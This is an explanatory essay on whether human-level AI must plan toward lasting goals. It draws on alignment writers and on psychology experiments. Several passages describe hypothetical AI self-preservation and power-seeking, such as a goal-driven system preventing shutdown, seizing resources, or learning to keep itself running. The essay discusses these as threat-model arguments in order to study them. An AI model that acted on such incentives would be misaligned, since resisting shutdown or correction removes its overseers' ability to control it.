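# Does human-level intelligence require planning toward goals?

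## What the question means: planning, habits, goals and utility functions

Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether human-level intelligence requires planning toward goals. The question is whether a system that can do nearly every cognitive task people can do, including tasks new to it, must choose its actions by predicting their results. Some think it must, because nothing else would cope with so wide a range of problems. Others think such a system could answer questions when asked, or run on learned habits, without pursuing any goal of its own. Others doubt the comparison with people, arguing that human goals are too vague and changeable, and sometimes too plainly absent, to show what a machine would need.

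### Searching and looking up

Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One has the rules and a search procedure called minimax, which follows the possible continuations to the end of the game and picks the move that guarantees the best result whatever the opponent does. The other has a lookup table that stores a move for every possible position on the board. If the table contains the same moves that minimax would pick, the two programs play identically, and an observer cannot tell them apart by watching ordinary games, however many they watch.

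If the winning rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, Shah's searcher still plays perfectly, but the program with the table loses to almost anybody. When the program to move has two crosses in a line and the third square is open, the searcher applies the new rule, finds that filling the square loses, and moves elsewhere if it can. The table still lists the open square, because that move used to win.

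The searcher plans, which means it chooses actions by predicting the results of several options and comparing them. Planning needs a world model, which is stored information that a system can use to predict the results of an action. The searcher's world model consists only of the rules for taking turns and filling squares. The searcher also has a goal, which is an outcome it chooses actions to bring about. Reversing the rule for winning changed only the goal, so the searcher recovered at once. The table has no entry for "what counts as winning", so the only way to correct it is to rewrite it. Alignment writers often call choosing actions by their predicted results "consequentialist reasoning", but they don't mean the ethical theory of consequentialism.

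People work in both ways. Suppose a driver plans a route to the doctor's office, and the first few miles are also her route to work. Her mind wanders, she misses the turn, and some minutes later she is most of the way to work. She knew the roads and wanted to see the doctor, but a habit took over. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, with no prediction of its results at the time. Unlike the program with the table, she notices the mistake and plans again, working out whether it is quicker to turn round immediately or carry on to the next junction.

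Psychologists can produce such slips in the laboratory. In *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018) showed people boxes with one fruit on the outside and taught them which key to press to collect a different fruit from inside. Before each block, they told participants that collecting two of the six inside fruits would now lose them points, and gave them a second and a half per box. Among the 23 people in the analysis, the median was five wrong presses in 72 such trials, though one person made 47. Forgetting does not seem to explain the typical slip, since the median participant still knew every pairing afterwards.

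The announcement is a version of outcome devaluation, the standard test for habits. An animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food undesirable, and if the animal keeps pressing, the pressing counts as a habit. The test can mislead if the subject still wants the outcome. Earlier studies fed people a snack until they were supposedly sick of it, and many kept working for more, apparently out of habit after a single day's training. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced the snack with money that turned into a loss, and most of the 107 students adjusted, whether they had trained for one day or three. Some of the earlier participants seem to have kept working because they still wanted the food.

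In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), Pereira, Godinho and colleagues tested mice in mazes where a light marked a new, randomly chosen goal on every trial and the shortest path often led away from the goal at first. They chose this design because an animal trained for a long time on a few fixed arrangements can learn a response to each and appear to plan when it isn't planning. After practice on an earlier layout, the mice chose the shortest path more often than chance on their first day in a new maze, even at junctions where heading straight for the light would have misled them. This is good evidence that the mice had a world model, in this case a stored layout of the maze.

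Reversing the rule of a game, spoiling a reward and moving the goal are all versions of the same test. The experimenter changes what an action leads to, or what the result is worth, and then checks whether behaviour changes before the subject has had time to practise under the new conditions.

The remaining concept is more technical. A utility function is a rule giving every outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. For an action *a*, the expected number is the sum over possible outcomes *o* of the probability of *o* given *a*, times the utility of *o*:

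EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the driver gives 10 to arriving on time, 7 to arriving late and 0 to missing the appointment. The highway gets her there on time four days in five, and on the fifth a jam makes her miss the appointment. The back road always gets her there late. The highway scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the back road 7, so she takes the highway. If a missed appointment were worth −10, the highway would score 6 and she would take the back road. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this kind exists for any agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions. But the driver can plan without one. She can imagine both trips and prefer the highway, and her preferences today may not be consistent with those she has next week.

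### Four claims

With these terms in hand it is possible to pull apart four things that people may mean when they say that a human-level system would "have goals":

1. It behaves in a goal-directed way: it reaches the same outcome from many starting points, and changes method when something blocks the way.
2. It plans internally.
3. It has lasting goals of its own, which persist from one task to the next without anyone supplying them.
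4. It acts as if it were maximising one utility function.

Psychologists who study habits use "goal-directed" for actions that depend on the value of an expected outcome, which is close to planning. In the alignment debate, the term often describes only behaviour. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about across many starting conditions and despite many obstacles, and he explicitly makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and found a socket.

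Goal-directed behaviour can occur without planning, at least in simple forms. In *Embodied Heuristics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2021) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It can move in a straight line or tumble into a random new direction, and it tumbles less while it senses a rising concentration of food. This rule tends to carry it toward the food from almost any starting point, since it soon changes direction if it is heading the wrong way. Similarly, the Sidewinder missile keeps adjusting its course to hold a constant angle to a heat source, so it swerves when the target aircraft does. Neither mechanism compares the results of several options.

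Gigerenzer's favourite example is a baseball outfielder, who he says catches a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without knowing where the ball will land. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) cast doubt on this in *The predictive outfielder*. They had people in virtual-reality headsets run to meet balls under gravity up to 10% stronger or weaker than Earth's. Someone who only tracks the ball's apparent motion should take a different path from someone who predicts the landing point assuming normal gravity, and the recorded paths fitted prediction. Still, predicting one landing point is not planning, which requires comparing options. The bacterium and the missile are safer examples, but modest ones, since a Sidewinder will not steer around a wall in its way.

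Goal-directed behaviour doesn't always come from a mechanism that stores a goal, so evidence for one is only partial evidence for the other. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. A habit of collecting keys could produce this, and so could a small extra goal. The moves alone don't show which explanation is right, and the team also examined the model's internal activity. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it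 has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have one.

Planning does not require lasting goals. Shah's searcher plans on every move, but given the reversed rule, it searches just as thoroughly for the opposite result, and when the game ends it does nothing. Similarly, a navigation app compares routes to whatever address the driver types in and has no destination of its own. Whether a planner that can do everything people do could also lack lasting goals is a much harder question, but the definition of planning doesn't rule it out.

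Most people seem to have lasting goals without having a single utility function. A farmer might want for thirty years to keep the family farm going and yet, when offered holidays in pairs, pick the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast. No assignment of numbers to the three places fits those choices, since the coast would need a higher number than the mountains, the mountains than the city, and the city than the coast. Keeping the farm going is still one of the farmer's goals. Gigerenzer points out that people systematically violate expected-utility theory even in small, well-defined choice problems, as researchers have known since the demonstrations of the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

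In a loose enough sense, though, everything maximises a utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, repeats this old observation with the example of a creature that only twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that gives the highest number to exactly those twitches. The same can be done for the noughts-and-crosses table, by awarding a point whenever the program makes the listed move, and for the farmer, by counting "the coast, when the alternative was the mountains" as an outcome in its own right. So the claim about utility functions has content only if there is some limit on what the numbers can be assigned to. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A". He admits that he does not know how to draw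 the line in theory.

### Why alignment researchers care

Much of the worry about advanced AI consists of predictions about situations that have not yet arisen, and those predictions depend on what goals the AI has. Shah quotes the standard line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A system that selects its actions to get coffee delivered has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, whether or not its designers considered shutdown. Soares reaches the same conclusion from behaviour, arguing that a system that is very good at getting around obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

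The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, extends this idea to resources and influence. Power helps with a wide range of objectives, so a capable planner has some incentive to gain and keep it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. The argument requires what he calls agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Carlsmith does not assume that such a system maximises expected utility or that it plans in all circumstances. People, for example, plan trips to New York but pull a hand off a hot stove by reflex.

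So Carlsmith's argument does not depend on human-level systems maximising a single utility function. It does require more than the goal-directed behaviour seen in bacteria. *E. coli* has no representation of a person who might kill it with disinfectant. Shah's searcher does plan, but this is also not enough, because its world model contains only nine squares and does not include an off switch.

Shah also warns that people often describe a thing as pursuing a goal because they don't know how it works. They once described the weather and the forms of living things this way, and they tend to drop such descriptions once they understand the mechanism. If "it pursues a goal" is only a stopgap of this kind, we don't know enough to extend it to extreme cases and predict that the system will resist shutdown. That prediction is much stronger if the phrase accurately describes how the system selects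 its actions. A human-level system would almost certainly know about off switches, since people know about them and the system can by definition do nearly everything people can do with what they know. People still disagree about whether it would use that knowledge to choose its own actions, and toward what ends.

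## The case that matching human ability requires planning

The argument that a human-level system must plan has four premises, though the people who hold it seldom write them out in this form:

1. A human-level system can carry out tasks that have many steps and are new to it.
2. Stored responses do not cover new tasks.
3. Without a stored response, the system has to predict what its possible actions would lead to, and choose among them by those results.
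4. Choosing in that way is planning toward a goal.

It follows that a human-level system plans toward goals. The first premise is close to true by definition, since people do such tasks and a human-level system can do nearly everything people can. The other three need more support.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers alignment, gives a good example of these tasks. Moving a bishop can win a chess game, which can win a tournament, and the prize money can pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program can predict the consequences of the move only on the board, but a person can see that the whole plan would work without having bought milk this way before. The person can reason forward from the bishop to the milk or back from the milk to the bishop, which computer scientists call backward chaining. The entry describes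 this ability to cross from one domain into another as a critical part of human intelligence.

### Why stored responses run out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the second premise on a website that supplements their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Road to Wanting*, on that site, starts with a thermostat that turns on the heat below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. In the simplest design, a strip of two metals bends with the temperature and trips a switch. This keeps a house comfortable in all sorts of weather. But if the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater never shuts off, because nothing in the device predicts that heating should raise the reading.

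Their next example is a digger wasp studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for trouble. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches. She dragged it back and went in to check again, and he reported repeating this forty times. People often tell this story to show how mechanical insects are, but leave out that Fabre later tried another colony of the same species, where a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. She may have learned from her failures or just had slightly less rigid rules. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't tell which.

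They suggest that a beaver can do better still. If the twigs it puts in a leaking dam are rotten and snap, it can expect other twigs of that colour to snap too, and fetch different ones. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but the example shows what they think planning adds, even if beavers don't do it. Unlike a fixed recipe for one dam, an expectation about rotten twigs is useful for any job that involves twigs.

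The clearest example is a driver who memorises routes ("sharp left at the gas station") compared with one who learns the street map. Yudkowsky and Soares give no figures, but suppose a town has 1,000 junctions, with three roads meeting at each. To get from any junction to any other, the first driver must memorise 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 routes. The map has only 1,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1,500 road segments, since each junction touches three segments and each segment touches two junctions.

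Suppose one road closes. The driver with the map crosses out one segment. If the average route covers 20 segments, an average segment lies on roughly 13,300 of the 999,000 routes, and the driver who memorised routes has to learn a replacement for each of those. She could instead memorise only the next turn for each combination of current junction and destination. Each entry would be shorter, but she would still need 999,000 of them. However, the driver with the map has to work out a path on every trip, which is one reason why people who know the map still fall back on habit for the drive to work.

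Stored responses can also come from past success. Arbital calls a system "pseudoconsequentialist" if it behaves somewhat as though it chose actions for their results but makes no forecasts. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle. It repeats moves that won before, which keep winning because Pong stays the same. Natural selection produced spiders that build webs to catch prey. It did this without a mind or a forecast, by keeping whatever had already worked. Selection could not adapt human desires to birth control before people invented it, so those desires remained suited to a world in which sex regularly led to children. Both the Pong program and natural selection rely on a record of past success, which a new task does not have.

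This is a strong argument against lists of responses, but a weaker one against habits in general, because a habit can cover situations the learner has never met. A driver who has learned to head for the tallest building will reach the centre of town from most junctions, including ones she has never seen, without a map. *E. coli* finds food in much the same way. So the second premise needs to say that no feasible collection of such rules would cover everything people do. The driver's rule fails when a river is in the way and the bridge is closed, and it gives her no way to work out what to do instead. Further rules might help, such as following the river to the next bridge, but we can't tell how much adding rules could achieve by counting junctions.

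### Predicting and choosing

The alignment writer Simon Skade describes planning as a loop with three parts. One part proposes a plan, another predicts its result, and a third judges how good that result would be. If the third part rates the result poorly, the first revises the plan or proposes another. Some AI systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, have distinct components for these jobs, which developers train together. Skade thinks something in a human-level AI must do similar work, though the AI need not be built that way.

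He illustrates the loop with a puzzle in which someone must use scissors to cut a hole in a sheet of paper and then climb through it. An A4 sheet measures about a metre around the edge, so a plain rectangular hole would be barely big enough at best. Most people have no stored answer, but they can imagine a spiral cut and see that it would fail, because it gives a long ribbon with two ends and no hole. Folding the sheet and making cuts from alternate sides, then slitting the fold almost to its ends, gives a closed ring. If the strip of paper is a centimetre wide, the ring is about six metres around, since the sheet has an area of 624 square centimetres. Someone who solves this without wasting paper has proposed several plans, predicted their results and rejected the bad ones.

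Habits are still useful inside the loop. A person who has cut paper snowflakes will think of folding the sheet sooner than one who hasn't. Practice also turns planning into habit, as when a learner driver gradually stops having to think about each gear change. Both points are compatible with the third premise, which is only that habits alone will not be enough when the task is new.

Another way to deal with a new task is to try things in the world and keep what works. This is fine for the puzzle if there is plenty of paper, but it scales badly. A task with ten steps and ten options at each has ten billion possible sequences, and many human tasks don't allow a second attempt. A surgeon can't learn by trial and error on the only patient who has a particular injury. A third way is to calculate the right action directly. Someone who wants to know how much paint a wall needs can divide the area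 by the coverage printed on the tin, without comparing the results of buying one, two or three tins. This is still consequentialist reasoning, because it selects an action by its predicted result, but it isn't planning in the strict sense of comparing options. The premise is therefore a claim about what is practical for long and varied tasks. Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved a formal version of one part of it, the need for a world model.

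Another of Skade's examples shows why the premise matters to people who worry about AI. If we knew the 10,000 steps that would cure cancer, we could write a program that carries them out in order and checks before each one whether anyone has asked it to stop. Nothing in the program would lead it to resist being stopped. We can't write this program because nobody knows the steps, and finding them is the part that takes planning.

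Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, reach the third premise through research on minds rather than alignment. They distinguish reactive agents, which respond immediately to what they sense, from agents whose thinking can detach from the present moment, as in remembering, imagining and planning. They doubt that anyone could scale up a reactive agent to solve varied problems in open-ended surroundings. Part of their evidence is that people with a reduced capacity for detached thought tend to be impulsive or short-sighted. This shows how human minds fail when they lose an ability they normally rely on, but a machine that never had that ability might manage in some other way.

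Arbital also warns that planning might appear in an AI even if nobody designed it. Natural selection does not plan, but it optimised for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced people, who do. Training an AI hard enough on difficult problems might likewise produce something inside it that plans, because planning is among the most effective ways to solve them. Arbital presents this as a worry, not a proof, which seems right since the evidence is a single evolutionary history.

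The fourth premise needs little defence if "goal" means only an outcome that the system chooses actions to bring about. Comparing the six-metre ring with the ribbon requires a standard by which the ring is better, and that standard is the goal for as long as the puzzle lasts.

### Imitating a planner

Arbital argues that an AI that imitates a planning person must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. This is a reply to the objection that an AI could have human abilities without doing any planning of its own if it only predicted what a person would do next and then did that, without ever deciding what would be best.

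*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives this reply in more detail. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and predicting the next one is the first stage of training for a language model.) Its example is a transcript on the internet in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer accurately, an AI has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what they know, and how they will apply it. If the answer is new to the world, the AI can't have memorised it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that can predict such an answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

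The argument is convincing for accurate imitation of new work. An imitator that fails on new work isn't a counterexample, because it isn't human-level. But some answers in physics require deduction and not planning, so the argument establishes planning only where the person being imitated would have planned. The imitator also doesn't have to follow the professor's steps, since it might reach the same answer by a shorter route that the professor missed.

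Representing someone's plan is different from having their goal. A detective who wants to know where a burglar hid the jewels may work through the possible hiding places, asking which would be hardest to find and easiest to return to. She does the burglar's planning without wanting to keep the jewels. An imitator could likewise work out people's plans without sharing their goals. If the person it imitates switches to a new project, a good imitator switches too. If engineers make the imitator more capable, it should get better at predicting what that person would do, whereas a more capable person would get better at achieving their own goals.

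Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments that prediction alone would lead to something more goal-like. The first is that a predictor of complicated things would probably have to steer its own attention toward the parts of the problem that matter. This may well be true, but it gives the system goals only about its own thinking. The second is that the best way to predict well is often to act on the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment. Acting on the world would be a much bigger step, but ordinary prediction training gives little reason to expect it. The training text is already fixed, so an AI gains nothing during training from a tendency to make its predictions come true.

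They also point out that the question is partly out of date, because developers no longer train language models on prediction alone. After training a model to predict text, developers reward it for giving answers that people find helpful and for completing tasks. A chatbot that starts a dirty joke may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word and still steer it to a different punchline, because its developers have trained it not to swear.

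### From "can plan" to "has goals of its own"

If true, the four premises support the claim that a human-level system plans internally, at least when it meets a task it has no ready response for. They also support the claim that it behaves in a goal-directed way on those tasks, since a planner that notices a closed road can compare the roads that remain.

The premises do not show that the system acts as if it were maximising one utility function. Arbital remarks that, because forecasts are uncertain, a coherent agent needs a utility function and not just a ranking of outcomes. But coherence is an extra assumption, since the premises do not imply that a system able to buy milk with chess winnings must have consistent preferences across everything it does.

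The premises also don't show that the system has lasting goals of its own. They concern only what it can do when given a task. Calling it "a planner" goes further, by implying that it is always planning, and always toward the same end. A barrister may defend one client on Monday and prosecute another on Thursday, and plan both cases with the same skill. No amount of evidence about that skill would tell us which verdicts she wants.

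She still has goals, though. She takes cases to earn a living and keep her reputation. Her example therefore shows that someone can plan for an outcome without personally wanting it, but not that anyone can plan without wanting anything. The program that searches for moves at noughts and crosses does plan, and it has no goal beyond the game, but it is nowhere near human-level. People combine general planning with lasting goals, which is some evidence that the two go together. The evidence is weak because people are one species and evolution shaped their goals along with their intelligence.

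Something has to start the planning and determine what it is for. A lasting goal could do this, as could a person's request or a trained habit of working on whatever the latest request describes. The premises don't favour any of these, so the stronger conclusion needs a fifth premise that rules out the last two.

Kugele and Franklin argue directly for the stronger conclusion. They think general intelligence requires an agent with "its own agenda", meaning that it prefers some states of its surroundings to others and acts to bring them about. Much of their support comes from their view that a mind is a control structure for such an agent. The rest comes again from human disorders, such as the loss of interest in doing anything. Their notion of an agenda is also broad enough to include AI systems that never evaluate how good a situation is and only carry out actions they have learned are generally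 useful, which are habits in the sense used here. One of their examples of detached thinking is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson generated possible answers, gathered evidence for each and compared them in response to clues that people had chosen.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares's 2023 essay on long tasks tries to supply something like the missing premise. He was answering people who thought the old predictions about goal-directed AI looked weaker because language models didn't seem to want much. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that these were more or less the same fact. He argued that the world is large and keeps upsetting plans, so a system that switches targets at each obstacle won't finish a long project. To finish, it must keep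 returning to the same target.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case. It argues that to finish long tasks reliably, an AI needs both skill at anticipating and getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep pursuing the goal. Its example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which changes its tactics at once when an opponent spoils its plan and keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

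The four premises already provide the skill. The disposition to persist is a new claim, and the argument needs it to get from an ability to a lasting goal. Stockfish is an awkward example of this disposition because it persists only within the game. If somebody knocks over the pieces or closes the program, it does nothing to save the game. MIRI is concerned with an AI that plans over the whole world, including the person who wants to close the program. The comparison with Stockfish explains why persistence would be dangerous in such an AI, but doesn't show that the AI would have it.

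It is also unclear how much persistence human-level work requires. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI without much drive might cure Alzheimer's disease, if it turns out to need only a simple drug. They think cancer is more likely to require an AI that understands biology far better than today's scientists do, and ageing is more likely still to require one that is dogged and strategic. No person has solved these problems, so they are better evidence about superhuman AI than about human-level AI. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly bases its case on new science equivalent to years of human labour. In *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critic has very different intuitions about which tasks need that much goal-directedness, and concedes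 that neither side can do much more than trade comparisons.

Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that some people give up at the first sign of trouble, but they answer that humanity's great achievements come from tenacious people. A human-level system must be able to do what those people do, so it must be able to persist for years if a project takes years. But this is again a claim about what the system can do, and somebody else might give it the project.

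Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed this point in reply to Soares. If a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most of some outcome X can answer just as well when asked about Y, it was using its knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes, and the person asking was choosing the target. Language models could already do this in 2023. When asked how to reach some outcome despite obstacles, they proposed a way, and when connected to tools, they often succeeded. If that is enough for "wanting", people can change what the system wants by typing a different prompt. The arguments about AI risk need a kind of wanting that people can't easily change or test for, and Christiano thought it was a "sleight of hand" to establish the first kind and then draw conclusions about the second.

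The ambiguity is easy to miss because Soares defines his terms carefully. He and Yudkowsky also do this in the *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they use "wants" only to describe goal-directed behaviour. But goal-directed behaviour alone doesn't imply that an AI will resist having its goal changed, because a system can steer around every obstacle to its current goal and still accept a new one.

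Soares argues that on long tasks, asking a reasoner for answers can't be kept separate from letting it act, because nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. For a research project with 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, a complete plan would need an instruction for each of 10²⁰ combinations. The practical alternative is to run the reasoner throughout the project, giving it each result as it arrives and asking what to do next. Soares says that calling it a question-answering system is then not reassuring, because its answers determine everything that happens.

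He is right that such a system would need watching. But asking an AI for the next step a thousand times doesn't obviously give it a goal that asking once did not. Suppose the project lasts six months and human reviewers rate the AI's work every hour by how much it seems likely to help. Training on those ratings might produce an AI that cares about the result in six months, one that aims to please the reviewer this hour, or one with no particular aim beyond doing the next step well. Together, the AI, the reviewers and the repeated questions would work around obstacles and finish the project, so by Soares's definition the whole arrangement wants the result. But finishing the project doesn't settle whether the AI itself wants it.

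Christiano also expects AIs to become more likely to want things as they improve, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that gets high reward in a great many situations will likely end up wanting reward, or something that usually comes with it. He sees no special link between wanting things and the length of the task. Soares expects an AI to want a mix of things that merely went along with success in training, not necessarily what its developers trained it to pursue. In the same way, people's taste for good meals and admiring friends once went along with having descendants.

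Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Soares's claim implies that they should also have become more goal-directed. MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned more than earlier ones and, in MIRI's judgement, acted more tenaciously. If that pattern holds for later models, it supports the correlation Soares describes. Answering Christiano would also require checking whether the models tenaciously pursue whatever goal the prompt sets.

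### Building planners because they are useful

A separate argument is that people will build planners because planners are useful. MIRI notes that the leading companies are openly trying to make their models pursue goals, though it calls the argument about long tasks the "deeper reason". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect companies to keep pushing their AIs toward bigger problems and so toward more initiative.

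As a prediction about the next few years, this is easier to defend than the four premises. Customers find it convenient to give a machine a goal and come back when the work is done. Planning can also find methods nobody had thought of. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished professional players, and a program that only copied experts probably would not have found it.

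This argument is weaker support for the claim that human-level intelligence requires planning, because it describes what people are likely to choose, and other approaches might also work. Customers need the person and the machine to reach the goal together, so a person could keep the long-term aim and give the AI one day's work at a time. This becomes less convenient as the AI gets better than the person at deciding what to do next, and competition may push people to hand over more of the decisions.

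The two arguments have different consequences for policy. If human-level ability requires planning, a law against building AI that plans would also ban human-level AI. If planning is profitable but not required, the law would cost money, and legislators could ask for an estimate of that cost.

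## The case that an AI could match humans without goals of its own

Even if a human-level system has to plan, a person could give it the goal. Several writers think a capable AI would need no goals beyond those people give it. They believe evolution gave people both great abilities and goals of their own, and that a machine could have the abilities alone.

### Answering only when asked

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models already have general intelligence, which they define as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Critics object that the models don't form goals of their own or start anything unprompted. Chen and colleagues agree, and add that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy",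 even though people happen to have both. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when someone asks.

Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, wrote that he would press a student for much more argument that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. Intelligence could still depend on autonomy even if the two are different things, just as a candle flame depends on oxygen.

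Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues accuse critics who say that general intelligence needs a body of a bias toward humans, since most people would call an alien intelligent even if it only communicated by radio. Story replied that the alien might well be intelligent but would lack human abilities such as motor control, and that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. His objection is about bodies, but a similar one applies to autonomy. If human cognitive tasks include deciding what to work on, a system that never makes that decision can't do all of them.

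How serious this is depends on what "forming new goals" means. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds that the test server is down and restarts it. Restarting the server is a new goal formed in a new situation, but the agent has it only because of the user's request. Any planner that deals with obstacles can form goals like this. People also choose goals that nobody asked them to pursue, as when a biologist decides to spend her career on frogs. But a question-answering AI could do the thinking behind her choice if she asked it which animal was most worth studying. It would lack only the tendency to start studying frogs itself, which looks more like a disposition than an ability. A retired mathematician who works only on problems her friends bring her can be as good at mathematics as she was when she chose her own problems.

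The comparison with Delphi is still too narrow, because some jobs require noticing that something needs doing. A night nurse has to see that a patient is getting worse before anyone asks about that patient. An AI that responds only when asked could not do this, but one with a standing instruction to watch everyone on the ward could. Its goal might last for years, though the hospital would have supplied it and could withdraw it.

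### What training selects for

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that many people expect intelligence and goals to come together because every intelligence we know of arose through evolution. Evolution kept or discarded whole organisms. An animal that died before breeding left no descendants, so mental abilities lasted only if they served survival and reproduction.

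Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the numbers inside it so that it makes fewer errors at predicting text, answering questions or following instructions. Developers then keep the designs and training methods that give useful results. Nothing in this process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist. A fleet of self-driving cars can pool what each car encounters, so the knowledge survives even if a car is scrapped. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that an AI applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He compares AI development to breeding cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to manage them. He doesn't find this wholly reassuring, because systems that people select for being pleasing could do great harm in trying to please them.

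Drexler's claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. He grants that AI systems can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, because they learn from text written by people who behave that way or because developers train them with rewards. He thinks these tendencies depend on choices that people can change, whereas survival shaped everything about an animal. In January 2026 he revised the essay, renaming it *The Resource Frame* and stating explicitly that AI systems "can and do" behave in goal-directed ways.

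Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from evolution in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It. Natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts because squirrels with that urge survived more winters. Training an AI likewise strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the programmers had it in mind. So a system could learn to keep itself running even if developers never reward that directly. This tendency won't help a system answer a single question, but it might help one finish a task that takes days if the system could crash or run out of money before the end, and training would then strengthen it. Drexler's contrast with evolution is therefore most convincing for systems that developers train on short, separate tasks.

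Drexler also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who say dangerous autonomy will emerge in every sufficiently capable AI. Their claim is universal, so one workable design without such autonomy would refute it. The logic is right, but Drexler still needs to show that such a design could do what people do.

### Dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests that general intelligence could belong to a large collection of AI services rather than to a single system. The collection would include a service for developing new services, so it could handle a new kind of task by building something to do it. Each service would aim at a limited result, with limited resources and time. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which may need to know an enormous amount about the world but doesn't need a strategy for changing it. The collection could also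 produce systems that plan and act, but those systems would not drive progress.

Planning would be one of the services. A design system could search for new designs, discuss them with a client and propose the best. For large projects, Drexler wants AI systems to work as people do in a well-run organisation. Some would draft alternative plans and others would criticise them. People would choose between the plans, and only a chosen plan would be acted on. Further systems would carry out parts of it with limited authority and budgets, while others monitored the results.

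Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model fitted the facts well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. A single language model can translate, write software and draft plans, which seems to count against the idea of many specialised services. But Drexler has said that these services are roles, and that dividing labour between them does not mean dividing competence. One very capable model could draft a plan in one session and criticise it in another.

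This makes his proposal more relevant to the question of what a human-level system requires, and also harder to defend. Either a person or an AI has to fit the pieces of a large project together. If a person does it, the project can be no more ambitious than what that person can plan. If an AI does it, that AI must be able to plan across a very wide scope, even if it only makes proposals. So dividing the work limits what a general planner can do with its plans, but doesn't remove the need for one.

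Rohin Shah describes other designs in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. In one, people set the AI's goal in ordinary language, and the AI interprets it with common sense. If they ask it to tidy the house and then want it to stop and cook dinner, it doesn't resist, because it understands that they never wanted it to keep tidying against their wishes. It would work around a locked cupboard but would not treat a change of mind as another obstacle. Shah also sketches a version of Drexler's services in which a planner spends an hour working out how to reach some distant result. A separate system then spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever continues the work. Each system tries to do well only within its own hour.

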